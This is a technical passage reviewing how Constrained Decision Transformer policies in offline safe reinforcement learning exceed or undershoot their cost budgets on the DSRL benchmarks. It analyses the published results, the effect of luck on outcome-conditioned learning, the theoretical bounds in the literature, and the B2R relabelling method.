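
### The same policies at two budgets

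The most direct test plots realized cost against the requested budget. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) did this for trained CDT policies in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fixing the return request at the return of the best trajectory in the data and varying only the cost request. In the original CDT paper's plot, realized cost rose with the budget and stayed below it. Wachi and colleagues instead found that one policy exceeded the budget, one stayed far below it, and one did either, depending on the budget.

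Their result tables show how large the gaps can be. They tested the same trained policies at budgets of 20 and 40 on nine tasks, five from BulletSafetyGym and four speed-limited running tasks from SafetyGymnasium. Multiplying each normalized cost by its budget gives the realized cost:

| Task | Steps per episode | Realized cost, budget 20 | Realized cost, budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 200 | 18.0 | 44.0 |
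| Ant-Circle | 500 | 44.6 | 31.6 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 19.6 | 39.6 |
| Drone-Run | 200 | 6.8 | 35.6 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Ant-Velocity | 1,000 | 7.2 | 32.4 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 1,000 | 2.4 | 22.4 |

With a budget of 20, CDT exceeded the limit on two of the nine tasks, Ant-Circle (a normalized cost of 2.23) and Drone-Circle (1.12). Its normalized costs on Walker2d and HalfCheetah were close to zero, at 0.01 and 0.03. With a budget of 40, it exceeded the limit only on Ant-Run (1.10), and Drone-Circle was at the limit.

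The budget clearly has some effect, since cost rises with it on seven of the nine tasks. On Car-Circle, cost matches the budget almost exactly, and normalized reward rises from 0.73 to 0.80 when the budget doubles. On Ant-Circle, however, cost was 32 with a budget of 40 and higher with a budget of 20, so an operator who lowered the budget for extra safety would have made the policy less safe. This may be a quirk of one network, because the reported standard deviation of Ant-Circle's cost is 0.00 at both budgets, which would be surprising for five independently trained networks.

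Leaving part of the budget unused matters less on some tasks than on others. CDT earned a normalized reward of 0.96 on HalfCheetah, so it had little left to gain there, but it earned only 0.68 on Hopper at a budget of 20. Wachi and colleagues' method, which also uses a CDT policy but searches for better return and cost targets, reached 0.83 on Hopper and stayed within budget.

### All 38 tasks at a budget of 10

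Chen and colleagues, who propose a diffusion planner, ran CDT on every DSRL task with a budget of 10, using three seeds and 20 episodes. They call this stricter than the usual protocol. For the SafetyGymnasium tasks, a budget of 10 is half the lowest standard budget.

CDT met this budget on 16 of the 38 tasks. The paper reports an average normalized cost of 2.61 for CDT, although the 38 listed values average 2.54. The worst results were on CarButton2 (12.87), CarCircle2 (11.92), PointButton2 (7.18) and CarButton1 (7.05). On CarButton2, CDT incurred a cost of about 129 when given a target of 10. These extremes raise the mean, and the median normalized cost is 1.50.

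CDT failed most often on the navigation tasks, where it stayed within budget on only 3 of 16. It met the budget on 2 of 5 velocity tasks, 4 of 8 BulletSafetyGym tasks and 7 of 9 MetaDrive tasks. On some of the driving tasks, it met the budget but earned little or no reward. On the MetaDrive task with easy roads and sparse traffic, for example, it had zero cost and a normalized reward of −0.03, slightly below the bottom of the reward scale.

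### Averages over three budgets

Bai and colleagues ran CDT from its released code as a baseline for a modified version of it. They trained one policy per dataset, used five seeds and averaged over the three standard budgets. Their table covers 34 tasks and leaves out the four button tasks, three of which are among the worst in Chen and colleagues' results.

On this measure, CDT's cost is below 1 on 23 of the 34 tasks, and its mean over all of them is 0.98. The averages for the three simulators are 1.09 for SafetyGymnasium, 0.77 for BulletSafetyGym and 0.95 for MetaDrive. The cost is within 20 per cent of the limit on only 8 of the 34 tasks, so Bai and colleagues' statement that CDT's costs tend to concentrate around the limit is true of these averages but not of most individual tasks. The SafetyGymnasium average, for instance, combines twelve navigation tasks that average 1.48, eight of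 them over budget, with five velocity tasks that average 0.15.

The next table collects the results. The averages for Wachi and colleagues come from their individual task results. For Bai and colleagues, "within budget" means that the average over three budgets is below 1.

| Source | Requested budget | Tasks | Tasks within budget | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CDT paper | 10 | 5 | 5 (100%) | 0.72 |
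| Wachi and colleagues | 20 | 9 | 7 (78%) | 0.68 |
| Wachi and colleagues | 40 | 9 | 8 (89%) | 0.69 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 38 | 16 (42%) | 2.61 as printed |
| Bai and colleagues | 20, 40, 80 or 10, 20, 40 | 34 | 23 (68%) | 0.98 |

### Why the numbers differ

The choice of tasks explains part of the gap. Without the four button tasks, the average in Chen and colleagues' table falls from 2.54 to 2.00, still about twice what Bai and colleagues found on the same 34 tasks.

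Tighter budgets explain some of the rest. Suppose a policy has the same realized cost $X$ whatever the user requests. At a budget of 10 its normalized cost is $X/10$. Averaged over budgets of 20, 40 and 80, it is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{X}{20}+\frac{X}{40}+\frac{X}{80}\right)\approx\frac{X}{34}.$$

The same behavior therefore looks about 3.4 times worse under the stricter test. The factor is smaller if realized cost rises with the budget, as it should. Tight budgets may also be harder to learn. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dataset may contain few trajectories whose cost is close to the requested budget.

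On the twelve navigation tasks that both tables include, CDT's average cost is 3.50 in one and 1.48 in the other, a factor of 2.4 that the budgets alone could explain. On the velocity tasks the averages are 1.53 and 0.15, a factor of ten, so something else must have differed. This is clearest on HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues' CDT had a cost of about 19 and a reward of 0.56, while Wachi and colleagues' had a cost of 0.6 and a reward of 0.96 at twice the budget. Chen and colleagues' policy was worse on both measures, probably because of differences in the training or the return request.

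The return request can matter a great deal. Wachi and colleagues set it to the highest return in the dataset, which they call the typical choice. At a tight budget, this may be far more than the policy could achieve safely. Their own method adjusts only the requested return and cost, and it kept the average cost within budget on all nine tasks. This suggests that some of CDT's violations came from the requested values rather than the trained network.

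Chen and colleagues' table includes all five of CDT's original tasks at the original budget of 10. CDT exceeds the budget on three of them, with normalized costs of 1.60 on Ant-Run, 1.57 on Drone-Circle and 1.44 on CarRun. Harder tasks or a tighter budget therefore can't explain why its results got worse. The data had changed, though, because DSRL merged recordings from several safe-learning algorithms instead of one.

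When Bai and colleagues removed the fifth of trajectories with the highest returns from each velocity dataset, CDT's normalized cost rose on all five tasks. On HalfCheetah it rose from 0.04 to 0.48, and it reached 1.64 when they removed two fifths. Removing more data didn't always raise the cost. On Hopper, the cost was 1.50 when they kept only the top and bottom 20 per cent of trajectories, but 0.27 when they kept only the top and bottom 10 per cent. It is hard to see why less data of the same kind would make the policy safer, so chance in training probably played a part.

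Two groups using the same public code can still get different results. On Ant-Run, Wachi and colleagues report normalized costs of 0.90 at a budget of 20 and 1.10 at 40, while Bai and colleagues report an average of 0.56 over budgets of 10, 20 and 40. Even if Wachi and colleagues' policy had zero cost at a budget of 10, its average over the three budgets would be 0.67.

All three sets of results also come from papers that propose a competing method, whose authors had little reason to look for settings in which CDT does well. Bai and colleagues used the recommended settings for CDT but tuned one of their own method's coefficients for each task. Wachi and colleagues had more reason to train CDT well, because their method needs a trained CDT policy and would perform worse if that policy were badly trained. The original CDT authors had an incentive to find settings that favored CDT.

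### What an average below 1 can hide

Averaging cost over episodes matches the CMDP's limit, but an operator may also want to know what share of episodes go over budget. None of the three papers reports this share, though it could be calculated from the costs of the individual test episodes without new training.

The published averages do put a limit on it. Since cost is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

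$$P(C>\kappa)\le\frac{\mathbb E[C]}{\kappa},$$

so the share of episodes over budget can't be larger than the normalized cost. This is a strong guarantee for Wachi and colleagues' Walker2d policy at a budget of 20: if its measured average of 0.01 is accurate, at most one episode in a hundred goes over. It says very little about their Ant-Run policy, at 0.90. Suppose that 17 out of 20 episodes each cost 21 and the other three cost nothing. The average is then 17.85, or 0.89 of the budget, and the policy counts as safe although 85 per cent of its episodes were over the limit.

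An average above 1 is just as ambiguous. Ant-Circle had an average cost of 44.6 against a budget of 20. Its episodes last 500 steps, and each step can cost at most 1. If a share $p$ of episodes goes over budget, those episodes cost at most 500 each and the rest at most 20, so

$$44.6\le 500p+20(1-p),\qquad p\ge\frac{44.6-20}{500-20}\approx 0.05.$$

The ant may therefore have far exceeded its cost budget in about one episode in twenty, or moderately exceeded it in every episode. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, which pose very different problems for anyone trying to fix the policy.

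Averaging over budgets is harder to justify than averaging over episodes, because a low cost at one budget can offset a violation at another. Ant-Run's 0.90 and 1.10 average to 1.00, which hides the violation. Averaging over tasks also hides violations. Wachi and colleagues' nine results at a budget of 20 average 0.68, slightly better than the original paper's 0.72, although two of the nine tasks are over budget.

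Single entries can also be imprecise. For the car in the earlier example, which has a cost of 90 on one trip in ten and none on the rest, the standard error of the average cost is about 3.5 over 60 independent episodes (three seeds with 20 episodes each). At a budget of 10, that is 0.35 in normalized cost, before counting any differences between training runs. Wachi and colleagues report a cost of 0.81 for Ant-Velocity at a budget of 40, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across runs.

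This matters because the tables use a sharp cutoff. Liu and colleagues rank safety above reward, so later papers compare rewards only among methods that count as safe. On one driving task in Chen and colleagues' table, CDT counts as safe at 0.98, but another 60 episodes could easily have put it over the limit.

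## Why realized cost departs from the request

Differences in training settings probably explain part of the disagreement between the tests above. But a conditioned policy can miss its budget even with unlimited data and a perfect network, because it learns from the total costs of recorded trajectories, which depend partly on chance.

### What an ideal conditioned policy does

Let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the data-collecting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $P_\beta$ stand for probabilities in the data it produces. The user requests a return $\rho$ and a cost $\kappa$. In this section, $R$ and $C$ are the return and cost from the current state to the end of the episode, so they correspond to the RTG and CTG. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, supervised training reproduces the frequency of each action among the recordings that match the request:

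$$\pi(a\mid s,\rho,\kappa)=P_\beta(a\mid s,\,R=\rho,\,C=\kappa).$$

The probability that a recording contains action $a$ and also matches the request has two equivalent forms:

$$P_\beta(a\mid s,\rho,\kappa)\,P_\beta(\rho,\kappa\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,P_\beta(\rho,\kappa\mid s,a).$$

Dividing by $P_\beta(\rho,\kappa\mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule for the policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s,\rho,\kappa)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(\rho,\kappa\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(\rho,\kappa\mid s)}.$$

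The ideal policy is the data-collecting policy, reweighted by how likely each action is to lead to the requested totals. Suppose the recorded drivers braked at a junction 20 per cent of the time and overtook the other 80 per cent. If 30 per cent of the braking trips matched the request, but only 5 per cent of the overtaking trips did, the weights are 0.06 and 0.04, so the policy brakes 60 per cent of the time.

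Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derived this formula for return alone in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* Bai and colleagues extended it to return and cost together, and Wachi and colleagues write it with probability densities for continuous totals. In every version, an action's weight depends on how often it leads to the target, not on its average cost.

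### Luck

In a simple example, each episode has a single decision. Action A earns 10 and costs either 0 or 20, with equal chance. Action B earns 5 and always costs 0. The recordings contain both actions equally often, and the user requests a return of 10 at a cost of 0.

Half of the A recordings and none of the B recordings match that request. The ideal policy therefore always takes A, so its expected cost is 10 and half of its episodes cost 20. More data would not help, because the policy has already learned the correct frequencies. The request selects only the recordings in which A cost 0, so the policy imitates those without accounting for the ones in which A cost 20.

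Changing the request to "at most 0" does not help either. Costs are never negative, so the same recordings match as before. If the user drops the return request and asks only for a cost of at most 0, all B recordings and half the A recordings match. The policy then takes A a third of the time, for an expected cost of about 3.3. That figure also depends on how often whoever collected the data took A. If they had taken it 90 per cent of the time, the policy would take it about 82 per cent of the time, for an expected cost of 8.2.

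In this example, the user could get a cost of 0 by requesting a return of 5. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a counterexample in which no request works, and it also applies to cost. Suppose careful driving has a cost of 0 on 90 per cent of trips and 20 on the rest, careless driving has a cost of 0 on 10 per cent of trips and 20 on the rest, and both earn the same return. Only 10 per cent of the recorded trips were careful. Careful trips with a cost of 0 therefore make up 9 per cent of the data, and so do careless trips with a cost of 0. When the user requests a cost of 0, the policy drives carelessly half the time and has an expected cost of 10, whereas always driving carefully would have an expected cost of 2. Requesting 20, the only other cost in the data, makes the policy drive carelessly almost all the time.

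*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) makes the same point with a gambling problem. One action always gives a reward of 1, and two others are gambles with negative average reward. When the user requests a reward of 1, the policy chooses one of the gambles a third of the time, because that gamble sometimes gives exactly 1. The policy's average reward is therefore −0.17 instead of the requested 1.

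They also prove when a request is reliably achievable. Let $z$ be the requested outcome and $I(\tau)$ the outcome of trajectory $\tau$. An ideal conditioned policy achieves $z$ every time if and only if

$$P_\beta(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=P_\beta(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z).$$

In words, learning that a recording met the request must give no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A total cost of 0 fails this test in the A and B example because it shows how the coin fell. In traffic, a low total cost will often show that the other drivers behaved well.

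Paster and colleagues propose changing the labels. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups, and training penalizes any grouping that helps a second network predict the environment's next state. ESPER then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. If costs were treated the same way, every A recording in the example would be labeled with a cost of 10, and a request for zero cost would match only B.

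The ESPER experiments cover only rewards, on three tasks that each have a maximum expected score of 1. Conditioning on raw returns scored −0.02 on the gambling problem, 0.80 on Connect Four against a random opponent and 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. ESPER scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 on the same tasks. CQL, a value-based method, solved the gambling problem but scored only 0.61 on Connect Four, below the raw-return model, so a model that conditions on lucky outcomes can still outperform a method with other weaknesses.

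It is hard to tell how much luck contributes to the DSRL results. Paster and colleagues describe the standard locomotion tasks as deterministic or nearly so, and the DSRL velocity tasks use the same kind of simulated bodies. The random layouts of the navigation tasks do no harm if the policy can observe them from the start. But these robots sense only nearby obstacles, so hazards beyond sensor range are effectively random to the policy. This is consistent with CDT's many failures on the navigation tasks at a budget of 10, but CDT also exceeded that budget on most of the velocity tasks, where luck should matter little.

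### A bound for nearly deterministic tasks

If chance is the problem, a policy should do better when chance plays a small part. Bai and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for the cost-conditioned transformer, under three assumptions:

1. **Coverage.** From every starting state, the data-collecting policy achieves exactly the requested return and cost with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. **Near-determinism.** Each state and action have a usual reward, cost and next state, and the chance of any departure from them is at most $\varepsilon$ per step.
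3. **Consistency.** The request falls by the reward and cost of each step, as it does under the run-time subtraction.

For an episode of $H$ steps, the ideal policy then satisfies

$$\kappa-J_C(\pi)\le K\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

where $K$ is a constant. The same bound holds for the return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proved the return version in 2022, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a constant of 1.

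The $H^2$ arises because something unusual can happen at any of $H$ steps, and one such event can change the total by as much as $H$. The $1/\alpha$ reflects the share of lucky recordings among those that match. If 5 per cent of all recordings match the request, and 0.1 per cent of all recordings match because of chance at a given step, then 2 per cent of the recordings that the policy imitates were lucky at that step. A rarer request makes this share larger.

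With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\alpha=0.05$, $H=300$ and $K=1$, the bound is

$$0.001\times(20+2)\times 300^2=1{,}980.$$

If each step costs at most 1, no policy can incur a cost above 300 in an episode, so the bound can't be used to tell whether the policy will stay within a budget of 20. The bound falls to 20 only if $\varepsilon$ is about one in 100,000, or one unusual event in roughly 330 episodes.

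The true gap may be far smaller than the bound, but the dependence on $\varepsilon/\alpha$ is unavoidable in general. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a one-step problem whose only action gives a reward of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. A user who requests a return of 1 gets $\varepsilon$ on average. The environment is almost deterministic, but a return of 1 occurs only in the rare case where the outcome differs from the usual one, so $\alpha$ equals $\varepsilon$ and the ratio is 1.

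Brandfonbrener and colleagues also analyze policies that imitate every recording with at least a certain return, and obtain a bound of the same form. The same reasoning applies to asking for "at most" a given cost, with the inequality reversed. More recordings satisfy an upper limit than match an exact value, so $\alpha$ is larger and the bound is tighter. The bound still contains $\varepsilon$, so luck can still make the realized cost differ from the request.

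If the environment is fully deterministic, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the ideal policy meets the request exactly, however rare the matching recordings are. Rarity still matters when the policy is trained on a finite dataset. A second theorem from Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounds the difference between the ideal policy and the trained one, and this bound also grows with $1/\alpha$ and $H^2$. The part of the bound that more data can remove shrinks with the fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

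### Which side of the budget the theorem covers

As printed, the cost inequality above limits how far the realized cost falls below the request, but a safety guarantee needs a limit on how far it exceeds the request, $J_C(\pi)-\kappa$. The left side is the request minus the realized cost, so a policy with a budget of 20 and a realized cost of 300 gives −280, which satisfies the inequality trivially. This direction makes sense for return, where the user worries about a shortfall, and the paper appears to have carried it over to cost.

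The proof is stronger than the statement because it bounds the gap in both directions. Bai and colleagues work out only the return half and write that the cost half "proceeds analogously". They split the gap into the difference between the request and the total that the chosen actions would produce if every step had its usual outcome, and the difference between that total and the actual one. They bound the absolute value of the second part. In the first part, action sequences that hit the target contribute nothing, and the remaining error term also uses the absolute size of the miss, which is at most $H$.

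None of this depends on whether the policy lands above or below the request. Using absolute values throughout, the same argument seems to give

$$|J_C(\pi)-\kappa|\le K\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

when each step costs at most 1. If a step can cost more, the bound grows in proportion. A corrected theorem would therefore cover overspending too, although with the numbers above it would still be too loose to be of any use.

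The theorem also assumes that each training trajectory is labelled with the totals it actually reached. CDT's relabelled copies violate this assumption by design, since they pair a request for 90 with a trajectory that earned 70. The result therefore applies to a Decision Transformer with a cost token and true labels, and would need a further argument to cover CDT as trained.

### A two-sided result for finite data

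Wachi and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both directions and includes the error from limited data. Write $z=(\rho,\kappa)$ for the request, $\mathbf J=(J_R,J_C)$ for the realized averages and $\hat\pi_z$ for the trained policy. With $n$ recorded trajectories,

$$\left\|\mathbf J(\hat\pi_z)-z-\frac{H^2}{\sqrt n}\,\mathcal F(z)\right\|_\infty\le b(z)+o_P\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The double bars denote the larger of the absolute return error and the absolute cost error. The theorem splits the gap between request and result into a random term, a bias of at most $b(z)$ and a remainder that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ as the dataset grows.

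The random term is drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero, so it is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Before training, this term is as likely to push the cost above the budget as below it. After training, it is fixed, so the network makes the same error each time it receives the same request. Under suitable conditions, the function is also smooth, so similar requests have similar errors, and the correction applied to the request during deployment relies on this. Four times as many trajectories would halve the typical size of the term. The theorem does not give that size for any particular task, because doing so would require knowing the spread of $\mathcal F$.

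More data does not remove the bias:

$$b(z)=\frac{2\bar C_z(H^2\varepsilon+\delta)+H^2c_z(\delta)}{\eta_z}+H^2\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_{\text{model}}}{2}}.$$

Here $\eta_z$ is the probability density of the requested pair at the start of an episode and has the same role as $\alpha$. $\bar C_z$ is the pair's highest density at any point in an episode, or 1 if that is larger. The small number $\delta$ allows for slight noise in each reward and cost, and $c_z(\delta)$ measures how much the density changes between nearby requests. The quantity $\varepsilon$ accounts for larger departures from the usual outcome. The last term is the error of the best policy the network could represent.

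The bound is loose even without the small noise and the model error. Because $\bar C_z$ cannot be below $\eta_z$, the bias bound is at least $2H^2\varepsilon$. For 300 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this minimum is 180, nine times a budget of 20. The bound is larger for a request that is rare at the start of an episode, because its $\eta_z$ is small.

The two theorems need different things from the task and the network:

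| | Bai and colleagues | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Unlimited | $n$ trajectories, with a remainder that vanishes as $n$ grows |
| Coverage | The exact pair of totals has positive probability | The pair has a positive, bounded probability density |
| Noise | Rare departures from fixed outcomes | Rare large departures, plus small noise at any step |
| Network | Learns the ideal policy exactly | Can come close to it, and the training loss has a single best solution |
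| Cost bound as printed | Underspending only | Both directions |

Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a single best solution looks restrictive for a model as large as a transformer, and suggest that a tiny penalty on the weights could ensure there is only one. They also assume that the policy takes the whole history as input, while CDT takes ten steps.

The two theorems have nearly opposite coverage conditions. If rewards vary continuously, the chance of any exact return is usually zero, so $\alpha$ is zero and the first theorem does not apply. If each step costs either 0 or 1, total cost is a whole number and has no density, so the second theorem does not apply. CDT's original tasks combine continuous rewards with costs of 0 or 1, so strictly speaking neither theorem covers them. One could probably prove a version that treats return as continuous and cost as discrete, but neither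 paper does.

### Requests with few or no matching recordings

The theorems assume that some recordings match the request. When none do, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule are both zero, so the formula is undefined. The trained network still outputs an action, but which action depends on how the network extrapolates.

Conflicting return and cost targets are the most obvious reason realized cost departs from the request. They are also the best tested, because the CDT experiment used increasingly high return requests. Bai and colleagues also argue that a high return request with a low cost request is unreliable when safe, high-return recordings are scarce, but their experiments don't vary the two requests separately.

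Scarcity itself is harder to isolate. The table gives CDT's normalized cost at each stage of Bai and colleagues' test with high-return trajectories removed.

| Task | All data | Lowest 80% by return | Lowest 70% | Lowest 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Hopper | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.64 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
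| Ant | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On average, cost rises as high-return trajectories are removed, as the theory suggests. But it exceeds the budget in only one of the fifteen reduced datasets, and Walker2d's cost falls from 0.86 to zero at the last reduction. Hopper's normalized reward falls from 0.61 to 0.27 once the top 30 per cent of trajectories are removed, so the policy loses reward long before it becomes unsafe. The experiment removed trajectories by return alone and did not measure how many matched each request. It therefore supports the claim that thinner data can raise cost, but doesn't test the dependence on $\alpha$.

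Brandfonbrener and colleagues have cleaner evidence for rewards. In their experiment, a point moves around a plane with a goal region at the center, and the recordings are random walks that drift toward the top right. In one version, the point earns 1 per step inside the goal and loses 1 per step in a ring around it. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring, so few recordings, if any, have a positive return. Neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to achieve one. Both did well when the reward instead decreased gradually with distance from the goal. The ring resembles a hazard that a DSRL robot must cross, although here the penalty is part of the reward.

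Such recordings can be extremely rare. The same paper constructs a deterministic problem with four states in which return conditioning needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recordings to learn the better first action, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about ten billion recordings. A method that learns the value of each transition needs only enough examples of individual transitions, because it can combine them.

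Stitching means combining parts of different recordings into one trajectory. Without it, a feasible request can have no matching recording. Suppose one group of drivers always starts at the depot, sometimes drives carefully to the bridge, and then always speeds. Another group starts at the bridge and drives safely from there. A safe trip from the depot is possible, and the data contain both halves of it, but no recording that starts at the depot matches a request for low total cost.

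Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return conditioning can fail on a problem with this structure even with unlimited data. They also tested two point-mass datasets. On the easier one, the common behavior from the starting area led to states from which other recordings continued to the goal. A simple network that received only the current state and the return request did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. They attribute its failure to its use of history, because every recording that began in the starting area missed the goal. On the harder dataset, extra trajectories led away from the useful states, and the simple network failed too. These tests covered only reward, so the link between failed stitching and overspending is inferred from the same mechanism. CDT's ten-step window might make the problem less severe than a longer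 history would, but this is speculation.

### What happens later in the episode

A request that is reasonable at the start of an episode can become unreasonable later. Suppose a trained vehicle makes a serious mistake with probability 0.001 per step and then incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining step. Over 300 steps, about 26 per cent of episodes contain such a mistake, and the average cost is 41. Over 600 steps, the average cost is 149, which is 3.6 times as large and close to the factor of four that $H^2$ implies. If the vehicle recovered after every mistake and incurred a cost of only 1 each time, the average over 300 steps would be 0.3.

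So the $H^2$ in the theorems describes a vehicle that never recovers. The CTG update is supposed to encourage recovery by tightening the request after an unexpected cost, but this helps only if the network responds to the change. None of the experiments discussed here varies only the episode length. The benchmark results suggest that length is not decisive by itself, because in Bai and colleagues' main results, CDT's normalized cost is much lower on the long velocity tasks than on the shorter BulletSafetyGym tasks.

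The last cause arises when a policy has used up its budget. Any further cost makes its CTG negative, which takes the input outside the training data, where the bounds no longer apply. The request can lack a match in the data even before the CTG turns negative. For example, a car that has left the road with a CTG of 0 may need several steps to get back. Every recorded continuation from that position then costs more than 0, so none matches the request.

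A negative CTG might make the policy more conservative, as a very strict request would, or it might make the policy erratic. These effects are inferred and have not yet been measured. A researcher could test them with CDT's public code by holding the CTG at zero instead of letting it go negative, and comparing the cost incurred from that point on.

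## Training transformers to treat the budget as a ceiling: B2R and RCDT

A plain cost-conditioned transformer makes poor use of recorded trajectories whose cost is below the budget, although the user would accept the behavior in them. Its likelihood loss treats return and cost alike, so it doesn't reflect that return is a goal and cost is a limit.

Su and colleagues call this the "symmetry fallacy". They point out that a mistake about return loses some reward, while a mistake about cost can break the limit.

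CDT's relabelling only partly teaches the model to treat the budget as a ceiling. It pairs high return targets with the best trajectory within the budget, but the original trajectories stay in the data and still train the model to match their costs. Two later methods go further. Boundary-to-Region supervision (B2R) rewrites the cost labels of all safe trajectories, while the Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT) keeps the true labels and changes the training loss.

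### B2R: the same starting budget for every safe trajectory

Su and colleagues presented B2R at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The designer chooses one budget $\kappa$ before training and discards every trajectory that cost more. For each remaining trajectory, the unused part of the budget is added to every CTG:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\big(\kappa-C(\tau)\big).$$

The states, actions and RTGs stay the same. In the five-trajectory dataset from the discussion of CDT, B2R with a budget of 10 keeps trajectories A, B and C, which cost 3, 8 and 10, and removes D and E. All three now start with a CTG of 10 and have RTGs of 50, 70 and 65. A user who wants the most reward can request a return of 70 at a cost of 10, without knowing that the best trajectory cost 8. CDT's relabelling would copy only B at this budget, while B2R also keeps A and C as examples of acceptable driving.

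Suppose trajectory A took four steps. The table shows its CTGs before and after realignment, along with two alternatives that Su and colleagues tested.

| Step | Cost | RTG | Original CTG | B2R (shift) | Spread evenly | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 7 | 1.75 | 0 |

"Spread evenly" adds a quarter of the 7 unused units to each step's cost and recomputes the CTGs. "Scaled" multiplies every CTG by 10/3. As with CDT's relabelled copies, only the shifted labels match the CTGs that run-time subtraction produces, which are 10, 9, 9 and 7 if the policy reproduces trajectory A.

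This match between training labels and run-time inputs probably explains much of why shifting gave the best overall balance of reward and cost on nine test tasks. Scaling sometimes earned more reward but exceeded the cost limit more often, and spreading the unused budget evenly did worse where costs were sparse. A fourth variant, which assigns the unused budget to randomly chosen steps, did surprisingly well even though its labels don't match the run-time inputs either, so the match can't be the whole explanation.

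The formula has a simpler form. The original CTG is the trajectory's total cost minus the cost so far, so the total drops out:

$$\hat C'_t=\kappa-\sum_{i<t}c_i .$$

The new CTG is therefore the budget minus the cost incurred so far, and it contains no information about the recording's later cost. Because the filter also makes the budget a ceiling, the model now has a remaining allowance to stay within instead of a cost to match.

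The filter still selects trajectories by how they turned out, so B2R remains vulnerable to luck. In the earlier example, where action A earns 10 and costs either 0 or 20, a filter with a budget of 5 removes only the A recordings that cost 20. When asked for a return of 10, the policy always takes A because the remaining A recordings match that return. Its average cost is then 10, twice the budget.

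### Position and the claimed guarantee

B2R also replaces the transformer's absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own code, with rotary embeddings. These rotate the vectors that the network compares when it relates one token to another, by an angle proportional to each token's position. The comparison between tokens at positions $m$ and $n$ then depends on position only through the distance $m-n$. Su and colleagues argue that this suits the realigned labels, since the drop from one CTG to the next is the cost of one step, wherever that step occurs in the episode. When they switched back to absolute embeddings, cost rose and reward fell on several tasks, including a circling car and a speed-limited hopper.

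The paper also offers a safety theorem. It assumes that the model implicitly predicts the cost $\hat c_t$ of each step, with an average error of at most $\sigma$, and that the predictions add up to at most $\kappa-\delta/2$ over an episode of $H$ steps. If no step can cost more than $C_{\max}$ and $\sigma H<\delta$, the theorem states that

$$P\big(C(\tau)\le\kappa\big)\ge 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta-\sigma H)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\right),\qquad \mathbb E[C(\tau)]\le\kappa-(\delta-\sigma H).$$

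The published proof doesn't establish either claim. For the probability claim, it shows that cost stays below $\kappa+\delta/2$ in the favorable case and counts that case as safe, even though this bound is above the budget. For the average cost, the assumptions support only an upper bound of $\kappa-\delta/2+\sigma H$. This bound is within budget when $\sigma H\le\delta/2$, but by a smaller margin than the theorem states.

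The assumptions are also close to the conclusion, because a policy is safe almost by definition if its predicted cost is below the budget and its predictions are accurate. B2R itself outputs actions, not cost predictions. Even if the assumptions hold, the probability bound is weak. With 300 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a budget of 20, $\delta=20$ and $\sigma=0.01$, it guarantees only that at least 38 per cent of episodes stay within budget.

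### B2R on 38 tasks

The experiments follow the usual DSRL protocol. The table gives normalized reward followed by normalized cost. "Safe imitation" copies the trajectories within the budget, without conditioning on a target return or cost.

| Simulator | Tasks | Safe imitation | CDT | B2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.42 / 0.73 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.62 / 0.50 |
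| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Tasks with average cost below 1 | 38 | 31 | 21 | 35 |

B2R exceeds the limit on three tasks: the two car-circle tasks in SafetyGymnasium (2.14 and 1.90) and Ant-Circle (1.36). Su and colleagues attribute these failures to datasets in which high reward almost always comes with high cost.

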